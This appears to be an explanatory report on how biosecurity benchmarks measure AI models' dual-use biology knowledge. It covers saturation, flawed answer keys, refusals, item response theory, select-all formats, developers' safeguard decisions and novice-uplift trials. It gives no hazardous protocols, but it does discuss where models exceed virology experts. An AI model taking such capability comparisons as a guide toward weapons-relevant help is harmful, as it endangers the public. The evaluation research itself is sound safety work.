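Flawed questions probably make up a much larger share of the questions that strong models miss. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical tests, had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 questions without seeing how other models had answered. On 94 questions that all twelve tested models had missed, at least eight had chosen the same "wrong" answer. The study confirmed a problem with the question or its answer key in 59 of these. An AI auditor may share the tested models' misconceptions, so the researchers have released the flagged questions for doctors to review.

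Removing the 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The only change in the order was that two DeepSeek models, which had been tied at 86.83%, ended up 0.3 points apart. Flawed questions tend to lower all the models' scores by about the same amount, so they affect how close a model seems to the maximum more than they affect its rank.

Refusals, by contrast, can change the order because some models refuse more than others. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.63% of the WMDP-bio questions, or about 8, and the other three models refused none. If Meta counted the refusals as mistakes, gpt-oss-120b scored nearly 86.9% on the questions it did answer, slightly above Llama 4 Maverick's 86.4%. The difference is still far too small to matter, but it shows that a few refusals can reverse the order of two models with scores this close.

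Refusals can make a newer model look less capable than an older one. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes an index that combines several biosecurity benchmarks into one score. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards that make them refuse risky biology tasks. The lower score then shows that the safeguards are working, but it is a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

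Marking software also introduces errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists grading problems as one of three kinds of invalid question, because a program may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected format. In Meta's biology and chemistry tests, Llama 4 Maverick and Code World Model sometimes formatted their answers incorrectly, and Meta used another language model to extract the answers before marking them.

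### How much one question reveals

A percentage score gives every question the same weight, whether almost all models answer it correctly or almost none do. Item response theory instead estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In a common version, the probability *P* of a correct answer is

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where:

- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability.
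- *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- *a* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty.
- *c* is the chance of success for someone with very low ability, often set to 0.25 for four options.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers often set the average ability of the tested models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The difficulty of a question "3 units too easy" for a model is then three standard deviations below the model's ability.

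On a question with *a* = 1.5 and, for simplicity, *c* = 0, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model one unit better has an 82% chance, so the question separates them well. If the question were 3 units easier, their chances would be 98.9% and 99.8%, and a tester would need a great many such questions to notice the difference.

Statisticians measure this with a quantity called information. When *c* is 0, the information from one question is

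*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*).

The information from the matched question is 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.563. The information from the easy question is 2.25 × 0.989 × 0.011, or about 0.024, so the matched question provides about 23 times as much.

The information from each question adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. A long test can still measure the strongest models poorly. If all 1,273 questions were 3 units too easy for a model, they would measure its ability only as precisely as 55 well-matched ones.

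Guessing matters for anyone writing harder questions, because it makes a question that is too hard much less informative than one that is too easy by the same amount. A model that gets a very hard four-option question right has usually been lucky. With *c* set to 0.25, the matched question provides about 18 times the information of one that is 3 units too easy, but more than 400 times that of one that is 3 units too hard.

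Well-chosen questions can make a test much shorter. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the language model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score. This cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99%. A shorter test would not by itself make a saturated benchmark useful for ranking models, because an accurate estimate of a 90% score ranks models no better than the score itself.

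The method can also find wrong answer keys. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) add a fourth number for each question, *d*, the chance that an extremely able model gives the marked answer. The formula above assumes that *d* is 1. If stronger models choose the marked answer less often than weaker ones, the key is probably wrong. Land and Bikel ranked questions by how well they fitted this pattern, using 114 models and seven benchmarks that did not include WMDP. GPT-5.4, drawing on several strong models' opinions, judged 95% of the 200 top-ranked questions to be mislabelled.

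Questions that every model answers correctly don't help in this analysis, because the answers would be the same whether a question was slightly or vastly too easy for the weakest model. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 questions, or 8% of their total, because all the models that write text gave the same answer, usually the correct one.

A single ability score may also be too simple for a mixed test. Averaging different kinds of question can hide what they measure, so the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has built a tool, based partly on item response theory, to look for several abilities within a benchmark. Two models with the same total on WMDP-bio could have quite different knowledge.

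### The hard questions inside an easy test

Ellison and colleagues at RAND used item response theory and found that recent gains on dual-use biology benchmarks are concentrated in the difficult tasks that still separate models. To learn what benchmark results can show about new abilities, they combined the statistics with a scheme for interpreting what the tasks involve. In theory, the difficult tasks on which models gained are relevant to real-world risks.

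This result is partly arithmetic, since models have little room to improve on tasks they already complete almost every time. But their continued improvement on the difficult tasks was not inevitable, and it makes a flat total score poor evidence that models have stopped gaining biological ability. The link to real-world risk is less certain, because it depends on a theory about which tasks matter rather than on observations of what people did with a model's help.

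This kind of progress can be hard to see in a total score. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of WMDP-bio's questions are hard and two models each get 1,091 of the other 1,173 right. On the hard questions, the older model gets 30 right and the newer one gets 50. Their totals are 88.1% and 89.6%, a gap of 1.6 points before rounding, which is within the 2.4-point margin for an independent comparison. On the hard questions alone, the gap is 20 points and the margin is about 13, so the newer model is clearly better at them.

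Keeping only the hard questions can create a gap between equally good models if the tester chooses those questions after seeing the results. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each score 90%, and each gets 51 questions right that the other misses. If the tester keeps only the 127 questions that A missed, A scores zero on them and B scores 40%.

A milder version of this error is to keep only the questions that last year's models missed, which can make any new model look like a large improvement. Some of those misses were bad luck, so even last year's models would score higher on a second run.

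Selecting the questions that models miss most often also selects those with wrong answer keys, as the medical audit suggests. A model could then do worse on the hard subset because it knows more. Experts need to check the subset before anyone treats it as a test of advanced knowledge. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, included a similar check after testing 21 models on 380 questions. Reviewers re-examined questions with extreme results, including the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly, and the benchmark withheld 21 questions from its final scores. The reviewers came from the group that wrote the benchmark and may have known who had written each question.

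Such an audit should include questions that models get right, because a wrong answer key can raise a score as well as lower it. *From Small to Large* mixed in 60 questions that all twelve models had solved, so its auditor could not assume that every question was suspect.

A sounder way to choose a hard subset is to pick the questions using one group of models, have experts check the answer key without seeing any model's answers, and then compare a different group of models on the fixed subset. This avoids favouring any of the models being compared, but it leaves fewer questions. With 100 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the subset could separate two models only if one was much better.

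## What happened when test writers changed the question format

Some of WMDP-bio's weaknesses come from offering four options per question, which gives a guesser a one-in-four chance and lets a test-taker work backwards from the answers. Test writers have tried to remove this help by making models select every correct statement in a list, write their own answers, or find the information in files and databases. These tests left leading models much more room to improve, but the models soon outscored experts on them too.

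### Selecting every correct statement

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of problems from virology experiments, often with an image, and the test-taker must work out what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that built it, recommends a format in which the model selects all the correct statements from a list. An invented item about home brewing shows how this works:

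> A brewer opens a bottle of beer two weeks after filling it and finds it flat. Which of these could explain the problem?
>
> 1. The cap did not seal
> 2. The brewer added no sugar before bottling
> 3. The bottle stood somewhere too cold for the yeast to work
> 4. The bottle is brown instead of green

The correct answer is 1, 2 and 3. Someone who selects only 1 and 2 gets no marks, the same as someone who selects only 4.

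Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open model from the AI company Reflection, gives the exact-match rule as a formula:

score = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*Ŝᵢ* = *Sᵢ*]

Here *N* is the number of questions, *Sᵢ* is the set of correct statements in question *i*, and *Ŝᵢ* is the set the model selected. The bracket equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise.

Each question lists four to ten statements. Someone who flips a coin for each of *n* statements has a (1/2)ⁿ chance of getting them all right, which is 6.3% for four statements and 0.1% for ten. A blind guess on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right.

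Ruling out an implausible option also helps less when any number of the statements can be correct. Most people would reject the brown bottle, but that leaves eight combinations of the other three statements, so a guess succeeds only 12.5% of the time. On a four-option question with one right answer, ruling out one wrong option raises the chance to 33%.

The rule also lowers the scores of test-takers who know a lot. If a test-taker judges each of *n* statements correctly with probability *p*, and the judgements are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is *pⁿ*. When *p* is 90%, this chance is 66% for four statements and 35% for ten. A low score under this rule therefore reflects strict marking as well as fewer lucky guesses.

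The experts' average of 22.1%, on questions in their own specialties and with internet access, is therefore better than it looks. If every question had seven statements, that score would mean they judged about 81% of the statements correctly, or fewer if their mistakes tended to fall on the same questions.

The VCT's questions also exist in single-answer and written versions, so the formats can be compared directly. Ho and Berg point out that models scored lower on the select-all version than on either of the others. Because the underlying questions were the same, this is good evidence that the format changed the scores. It also shows that written answers are not always the hardest format. A written answer may earn the mark by naming the main problem, whereas the select-all version requires the model to judge every statement correctly.

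### Questions that a search engine can't answer

SecureBio changed the content of the questions as well as their format. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions with web search, and SecureBio dropped the ones they could solve. It kept 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

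WMDP-bio's writers worked largely from published papers. SecureBio could include more unwritten know-how in the VCT, partly because the test covers standard methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work. SecureBio still left out a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

Experts often disagree about practical questions like these. Each answer key is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio found that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. The experts' 22.1% score may partly reflect disagreement within the field. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $37,000 for a study of how experts score on the Virology Capabilities Test when working as a group. A group would be a fairer comparison if the answers come from several people agreeing.

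Some models still beat the median expert on the new test, the VCT. The first was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, about a year before SecureBio reported the result. But the VCT left more room for progress. When WMDP-bio came out, GPT-4 was already within 18 points of the maximum, while the best early score on the VCT, 43.8% by OpenAI's o3, was 56 points below it.

### Written answers

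In 2024 OpenAI made an open-response version of ProtocolQA, the LAB-Bench subset on faulty laboratory procedures. The model has to propose a fix instead of choosing one from a list.

Converting an existing multiple-choice test to written answers is the cleanest way to measure how much the answer options help, because the procedures and the errors in them can stay the same. But the experts need to take the written version too, because their 79% on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA was also scored with options to choose from and is not a fair baseline for written answers.

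Correcting for blind guessing alone lowers a score of 79% on a four-option test to about 72%. If a model's score falls much further when it has to write its answers, the model was probably also using cues or partial knowledge to choose among the options, or the marking has become stricter.

Cloze scores on WMDP-bio give a rough idea of how much the question format matters, although they probably understate what models know. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 26 points lower under cloze scoring, whereas correcting for blind guessing would lower its score by only 9.

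Models can still guess on written-answer questions by listing many possible answers, unless the test writer prevents it. A model that lists ten possible faults in a procedure has a good chance of including the right one. Laurent and colleagues therefore tell models to return only the most important error in ProtocolQA2, the successor to ProtocolQA. World Class Biology (WCB), a set of 96 difficult written-answer questions from SecureBio, addresses this with a marking scheme that lists what an answer must and must not contain.

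For WCB, Reflection used a jury of three language models to mark answers by majority vote. All three jurors, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, were also among the 13 models in the comparison. A juror might mark answers that resemble its own too leniently, though this would change the result only if another juror voted the same way. The exact-match rule avoids this problem because a simple program can apply it.

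### Files, figures and databases

LABBench2, which Laurent and colleagues published in May 2026, changes the tasks as well as the answer format. Most of its more than 1,900 tasks require written answers, and many require the model to open a file or find a source. Across the task types both benchmarks cover, each model scored 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench.

Blind guessing can't explain even the smallest of these drops. On four-option questions, it adds at most 25 points to a model's score, when the model knows none of the answers, and only 10 points when it knows 60% of them.

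The rest of the drop has several possible causes, because Laurent and colleagues changed the questions, the materials and the answer format together. The new procedures are longer and more complex, and the database questions cover more obscure entries. Most of the questions about individual papers are new, but a minority are reworded versions of old multiple-choice questions. Separate scores for those would show the effect of the format much more clearly than comparing whole task types does.

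LABBench2 isolates the effect of the materials a model receives in one set of tasks. These tasks cover about 100 figures and 100 tables, each tested in three versions that all require written answers. In the first, the model receives an image of the figure or table. In the second, it receives the whole paper as a PDF and has to find the right part. In the third, it receives neither and has to find the paper as well. Scores fell at each step, and Laurent and colleagues were impressed by how well models read figures and tables when given the images directly. Much of the difficulty of the third version therefore comes from finding the information.

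The tasks on DNA sequences show a similar pattern. On one set, models did about as well when the sequence came in a file as when it was in the prompt, but very poorly when they had to retrieve it from a database. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores on the file versions were artificially low because its interface did not accept the necessary file types.

Open-ended tasks can still be marked automatically if software can check the result. Several LABBench2 tasks involve designing primers, short pieces of DNA that mark where a copying reaction should start. Many designs would work, so a program simulates the reaction with the model's primers and checks the outcome. The new cloning tasks are checked in a similar way, but the model has to plan the entire experiment, which is much closer to a biologist's job than choosing an option. There are only 14 cloning tasks, though, so each one changes the score by about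 7 points.

LABBench2 is better evidence about what models can do in research than about what was wrong with the old format. A model that knows the biology but can't find the right table will score badly on it. That failure matters to someone who wants an AI research assistant, but a safety team that wants to know what the model has learned would need the simpler versions too.

### How long the harder tests lasted

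In June 2025 Ho and Berg wrote that, of the three most common biology benchmarks, only the VCT was not largely saturated. Scores have risen steadily since then. The table's last column converts each score into accuracy on individual statements, again assuming seven independent statements per question.

| Test-taker | Date | VCT score | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in their own specialties | 2025 | 22.1% | 81% |
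| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 86% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | 91% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% | 93% |

The exact-match rule separates test-takers whose scores would be close together on an easier scale. In this calculation, the experts and GPT-6.2 Astra differ by 12 points per statement but by 39 points on the test.

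In April 2026, SecureBio tested the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on four question sets: the VCT, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) and WCB. The first three use the same select-all format, and GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on each of them. On WCB it outscored all but one expert, who had answered only two questions and could easily have been lucky.

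Open models were close behind. The next table compares GPT-5.5 with the best of the 13 models in Reflection's report, which counts refusals as wrong answers.

| Test | Format | Expert reference | GPT-5.5 | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Select all | 22.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% (newer version, text only) |
| MBCT | Select all | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| HPCT | Select all | 31% | 64.7% | 61.0% |
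| WCB | Written | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

The experts' scores are no longer a useful upper reference point on any of these tests, yet the models' scores are still far from 100%. The VCT is not yet saturated, although a SecureBio researcher called many biology evaluations "pretty much saturated" in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. The highest achievable score on the VCT is probably below 100%, because SecureBio has noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagree with the answer key. But Ho and Berg considered it implausible that half the questions were faulty, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 61% suggests they were right.

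The newest results are less uniform. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT and slightly higher on the HPCT, but lower on the MBCT and WCB. These scores exclude questions a model refused to answer, which can distort comparisons. In an extreme case, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the HPCT but still scored higher than GPT-5.5 by this measure.

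The harder tests also have far fewer questions than WMDP-bio. Two models that score about 60% on the VCT's 322 questions would have to differ by roughly 7.6 points for an independent comparison to tell them apart, so the three-point gain could be chance. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, but a margin that small can reflect only the variation between repeated runs. The uncertainty from the choice of questions is about ±5.5 points.

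The HPCT has only 100 questions. Reflection's 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on it, and by the usual formula, the margin of error for that 12.7-point gap between first and last place is almost 14 points. Reflection ran each model three times, which narrows the margin somewhat, as would comparing the models question by question. But the test clearly can't rank the models in between, five of which scored within one point of one another at the top. The problem here is too few questions, so a longer test in the same format would help.

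### How models learned what searches couldn't find

Changing the format removed most of the credit for guessing, but models then gained much of the knowledge the new questions tested. Random guessing would score at most 6.3% on the VCT, so it can't explain the rise in model scores from 44% to 61%.

Shortcuts and memorised questions are harder to rule out. SecureBio has since released VCT-v2, a 279-question version that it describes as more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. A model that relied heavily on cues in the original should have done worse on the new version, unless the new questions were easier in other ways. The similar scores are weaker evidence against memorisation, because a model that had seen the original questions would still benefit from any that SecureBio kept unchanged.

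SecureBio's explanation is that models have absorbed the combined experience of many specialists from fragments in papers, online forums and patents. A non-expert with a search engine may fail to find or connect those fragments in the time available, while a model has trained on a large share of them. Removing the questions that non-experts could look up therefore did not remove those that a model could learn to answer from text. Donoughe, who wrote *When AI outgrows our best scientists* on leaving the post of SecureBio's AI director, adds that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their know-how into words.

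A model that answers prepared questions well may still give bad advice in a laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed conversations from a 2025 trial and found that the models had often given novices incorrect advice. By then o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists on the VCT. A VCT question clearly describes the problem and lists possible explanations, but a novice may not be able to do either.

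Donoughe argues that once models know more than the experts who write a test's answer key, those experts can no longer tell a better answer from a wrong one, whatever the format. Donoughe suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments instead, because nobody needs to know them in advance.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of its Bio-Probe test, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which is too few to rank similar models. The results will also lose their value as a test if they are published and then included in training data.

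## What developers concluded from high scores

Developers kept using the older question sets after the sets had stopped telling models apart. In June 2025 Ho and Berg reviewed the biological testing that eight AI companies had reported for their latest models. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and most of the public sets were close to saturated.

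These percentages come from small numbers of evaluations: four of Anthropic's ten, two of OpenAI's four and four of Google DeepMind's five. Ho and Berg counted Anthropic's four LAB-Bench subsets as a single evaluation. Counting each separately would raise the company's share to seven of thirteen, or 54%, slightly above OpenAI's. The figures are a poor way to rank the companies, but they show how much all three relied on question sets. Meta gave almost no details of its tests on Llama 4, and xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no results.

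Ho and Berg suggested two reasons for using a test that nearly every strong model passes. An existing question set is easy to rerun, and it allows comparisons between rival companies' models. Developers described most of their other evaluations so briefly that outsiders couldn't tell what a result meant. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations, taken together, were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but did not rule it out.

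### Anthropic's precaution

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 divides the company's evaluations into rule-out and rule-in. If a model fails a rule-out evaluation, Anthropic can be confident that the model is below the level of concern. A rule-in evaluation gives positive evidence that a model has reached that level, but it is harder to run and usually involves human participants. Most of Anthropic's evaluations were rule-out, so a high score on them, like a high score on WMDP, did not prove that a model was dangerous.

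As Anthropic explains in its announcement, its policy requires stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also requires them for a model that the company has not yet shown to be far enough below that level of capability. These safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include programs that screen prompts and replies for help with biological weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model.

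Claude Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied ASL-3. Anthropic had not determined that the model had reached the level of concern, but it could not clearly rule this out. It called the step a "precautionary, provisional action". The table shows five of the evaluations Anthropic considered.

| Evaluation | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Up to 2.8 times the control score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
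| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72%, over five attempts |
| VCT | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four subsets | Human level on three |

WMDP-bio was not on Anthropic's list, and multiple-choice scores mattered less to the decision than one might expect. Claude Opus 4 missed the LAB-Bench threshold because it did badly on FigQA. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 all passed the VCT threshold, but Anthropic released the two Sonnet models with its ordinary safeguards. The VCT could no longer rule out the risk for any of the three, so the company had to distinguish them by other means.

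Anthropic tied its decision most directly to the planning trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, although every participant made critical errors. The ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. That was reasonable with such small groups, because a control average of 22% would have raised the ratio to about 2.9, which is over the limit. Ho and Berg point out that the upper threshold, five times the control score, is odd because a control score of 25% would put it at 125%.

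According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had also decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them. Anthropic could not rule out the risk, and that was a real reason for the safeguards, but it would probably have applied them to Claude Opus 4 anyway.

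Treating a model as having dangerous capabilities was at first a provisional step, but it has become routine. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, as having the capabilities relevant to making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having the capabilities relevant to known kinds, and gives it the same protections as Opus 5. Another high score on WMDP-bio would change little for these models, because Anthropic already assumes they are capable of more than the score could show.

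### Two readings of a high score

People who worry about the risk take a high score as a sign that a model could plausibly help a novice. Ho and Berg give the VCT the most weight because its questions are hard and practical, but they are wary of inferring from any test of this kind that a model would help in practice.

Sceptics reply that the questions leave out the hardest parts. Some laboratory skills come only from practice. An attacker would also need materials and a well-equipped laboratory, which virologists quoted by Ho and Berg describe as expensive and "difficult to acquire without being noticed".

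Ho and Berg accept these objections only in part. They find that expert virologists don't rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge is a matter of judgement, which questions can test, and many people already have access to equipped laboratories. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally considered tacit knowledge important, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated.

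How much a knowledgeable model could help depends on what stops most novices, which a question set doesn't measure. The model could make a large difference if they fail because they don't know what to do, but it could answer every question correctly and change very little if they fail because they can't carry out the work or get the materials.

### What happened when novices used the models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks,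 compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers had chosen these models for their high scores on ProtocolQA, CloningScenarios and the VCT, but those scores did not lead to a clear advantage on the core tasks. This supports the sceptics' point about manual skill, but not their point about equipment, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials.

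Too few people in either group finished for the result to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some results suggested a benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

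*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains on written and computer-based work. Ten people without a science background answered the test questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and 47 people with a technical background worked on the longer computing tasks. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

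On the VCT, the novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the expert average of about 22%. With AI, they beat the experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The AI group did better than the group without AI on every set of tasks except one of the eight, a long virology exercise. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper for that exercise, and they suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage. The exercise also had flaws, including a missing part of the instructions, but their explanation fits the idea that models help novices partly by finding the right source.

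Both studies can be right because they define success differently. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices only had to give correct answers, so they could do well by passing on what the model wrote. Models working alone often did even better. In the laboratory, novices had to use good advice to produce living cells or correctly assembled DNA. They also had to notice bad advice, and in the DNA work the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate manual techniques.

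A trial can also miss a gain when it measures how many people complete a whole chain of tasks. Suppose AI raises the chance of success on each of three tasks from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three then rises from 6.4% to 12.5%. In groups the size of Hong and colleagues', about ten people would finish instead of about five, a difference their trial would have missed more often than not.

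But small numbers probably don't explain the whole difference. A 3.4-fold gain is outside the range that Hong and colleagues consider plausible for a typical laboratory task, although a gain that large is impossible when half the control group completes the task. Both studies used mid-2025 models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the type of task is a better explanation than the choice of model. Neither study shows how much the stronger models of late 2026 would help.

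### What the old tests are still for

In 2026 developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, use the older tests mainly for comparison. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta compared Code World Model with three models chosen to represent what was already freely available. Code World Model had the lowest WMDP-bio score of the four. Meta judged that, on all the biology and chemistry tests taken together, the model performed at or below the level of the other three, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningful risk.

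Reflection makes a similar argument for Beam, but without using WMDP-bio. The biological risk assessment in the *Beam Model Technical Report* relies on SecureBio's harder tests, computer-based tasks, refusal tests and a small trial with people. Reflection kept only the chemistry part of WMDP, on which Beam scored 62.4%. The models it compared ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, so the chemistry questions still separated them.

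Reflection warns that this score measures knowledge on a forced-choice test. It doesn't show whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could combine its knowledge into a multistep task. Reflection also scored the answers by the probability Beam assigned to each answer letter, which gave Beam no chance to reason first, so 62.4% probably understates what it can do. The score is therefore not directly comparable with the 85% to 90% that recent Grok models scored on the same subject.

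Researchers also still use WMDP-bio for its original purpose, studying unlearning and filtered training data. Most models in that research score well below the maximum. Ho and Berg suggest this purpose may explain why many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than a laboratory problem.

### Is a model safe because it scores no higher than its peers?

The comparison with peers is about added risk. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, releasing another should make little difference. Added risk is a sensible thing to consider for an open-weight model, because its developer can't recall it after release. Meta and Reflection also compared their models with other open-weight models. Matching a closed model would be a weaker defence, because a closed model's developer can monitor users and block requests.

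The argument works best when the new model is clearly weaker. Code World Model scored about 8 points below the best peer on WMDP-bio, and 15 to 17 points below the best on the VCT, MBCT and HPCT. All four gaps exceed their margins of error.

It is much less convincing when the scores are equal and close to the maximum, as Meta's results for Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b show. The table compares the two models on WMDP-bio and four harder tests, with margins calculated from Meta's figures. In BioLP-bench, models must find mistakes in laboratory protocols and explain them in writing.

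| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b | Gap (points) | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-bio | 86.4% | 86.3% | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| MBCT | 41.8% | 47.4% | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| HPCT | 39.4% | 48.1% | 8.7 | 12.3 |
| BioLP-bench | 15.9% | 25.0% | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| VCT (text only) | 27.3% | 40.7% | 13.4 | 11.1 |

Equal scores on a nearly saturated test are poor evidence of equal ability. The WMDP-bio scores would have supported a claim by the developer of gpt-oss-120b that its model added nothing to what Llama 4 Maverick already offered, yet gpt-oss-120b was ahead on all four harder tests. Its lead on BioLP-bench is still statistically significant after correcting for five comparisons, though its lead on the VCT narrowly fails that stricter standard.

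Harder tests don't fully solve this problem, because they have few questions. On the 107 VCT questions that Reflection used, an independent comparison could not separate two models scoring about 50% unless they differed by more than 13 points. A developer could release a model 10 points better than the best available one and accurately report no significant difference. The new model would then join the baseline for the next release. After three such steps, the newest model would be 30 points above the original baseline, although no single release had shown a significant increase.

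Developers also have some freedom to decide when a model is level with its peers. Code World Model came second of four on BioLP-bench and clearly beat Qwen3-Coder, so "at or below" its peers can only mean no better than the strongest of them. Beam had the highest HPCT score of 13 models, by a fraction of a point, but Reflection still rated the model's effect on biological risk as limited because its abilities fell within the existing range. Both judgements are defensible, but they use the strongest available model as the standard.

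That standard does not measure whether the available models are safe. If all of them could help a novice, each new one might add little risk while the group added a lot. In Reflection's trial, ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. But nobody worked without AI for comparison, so the trial could not measure how much either model helped.
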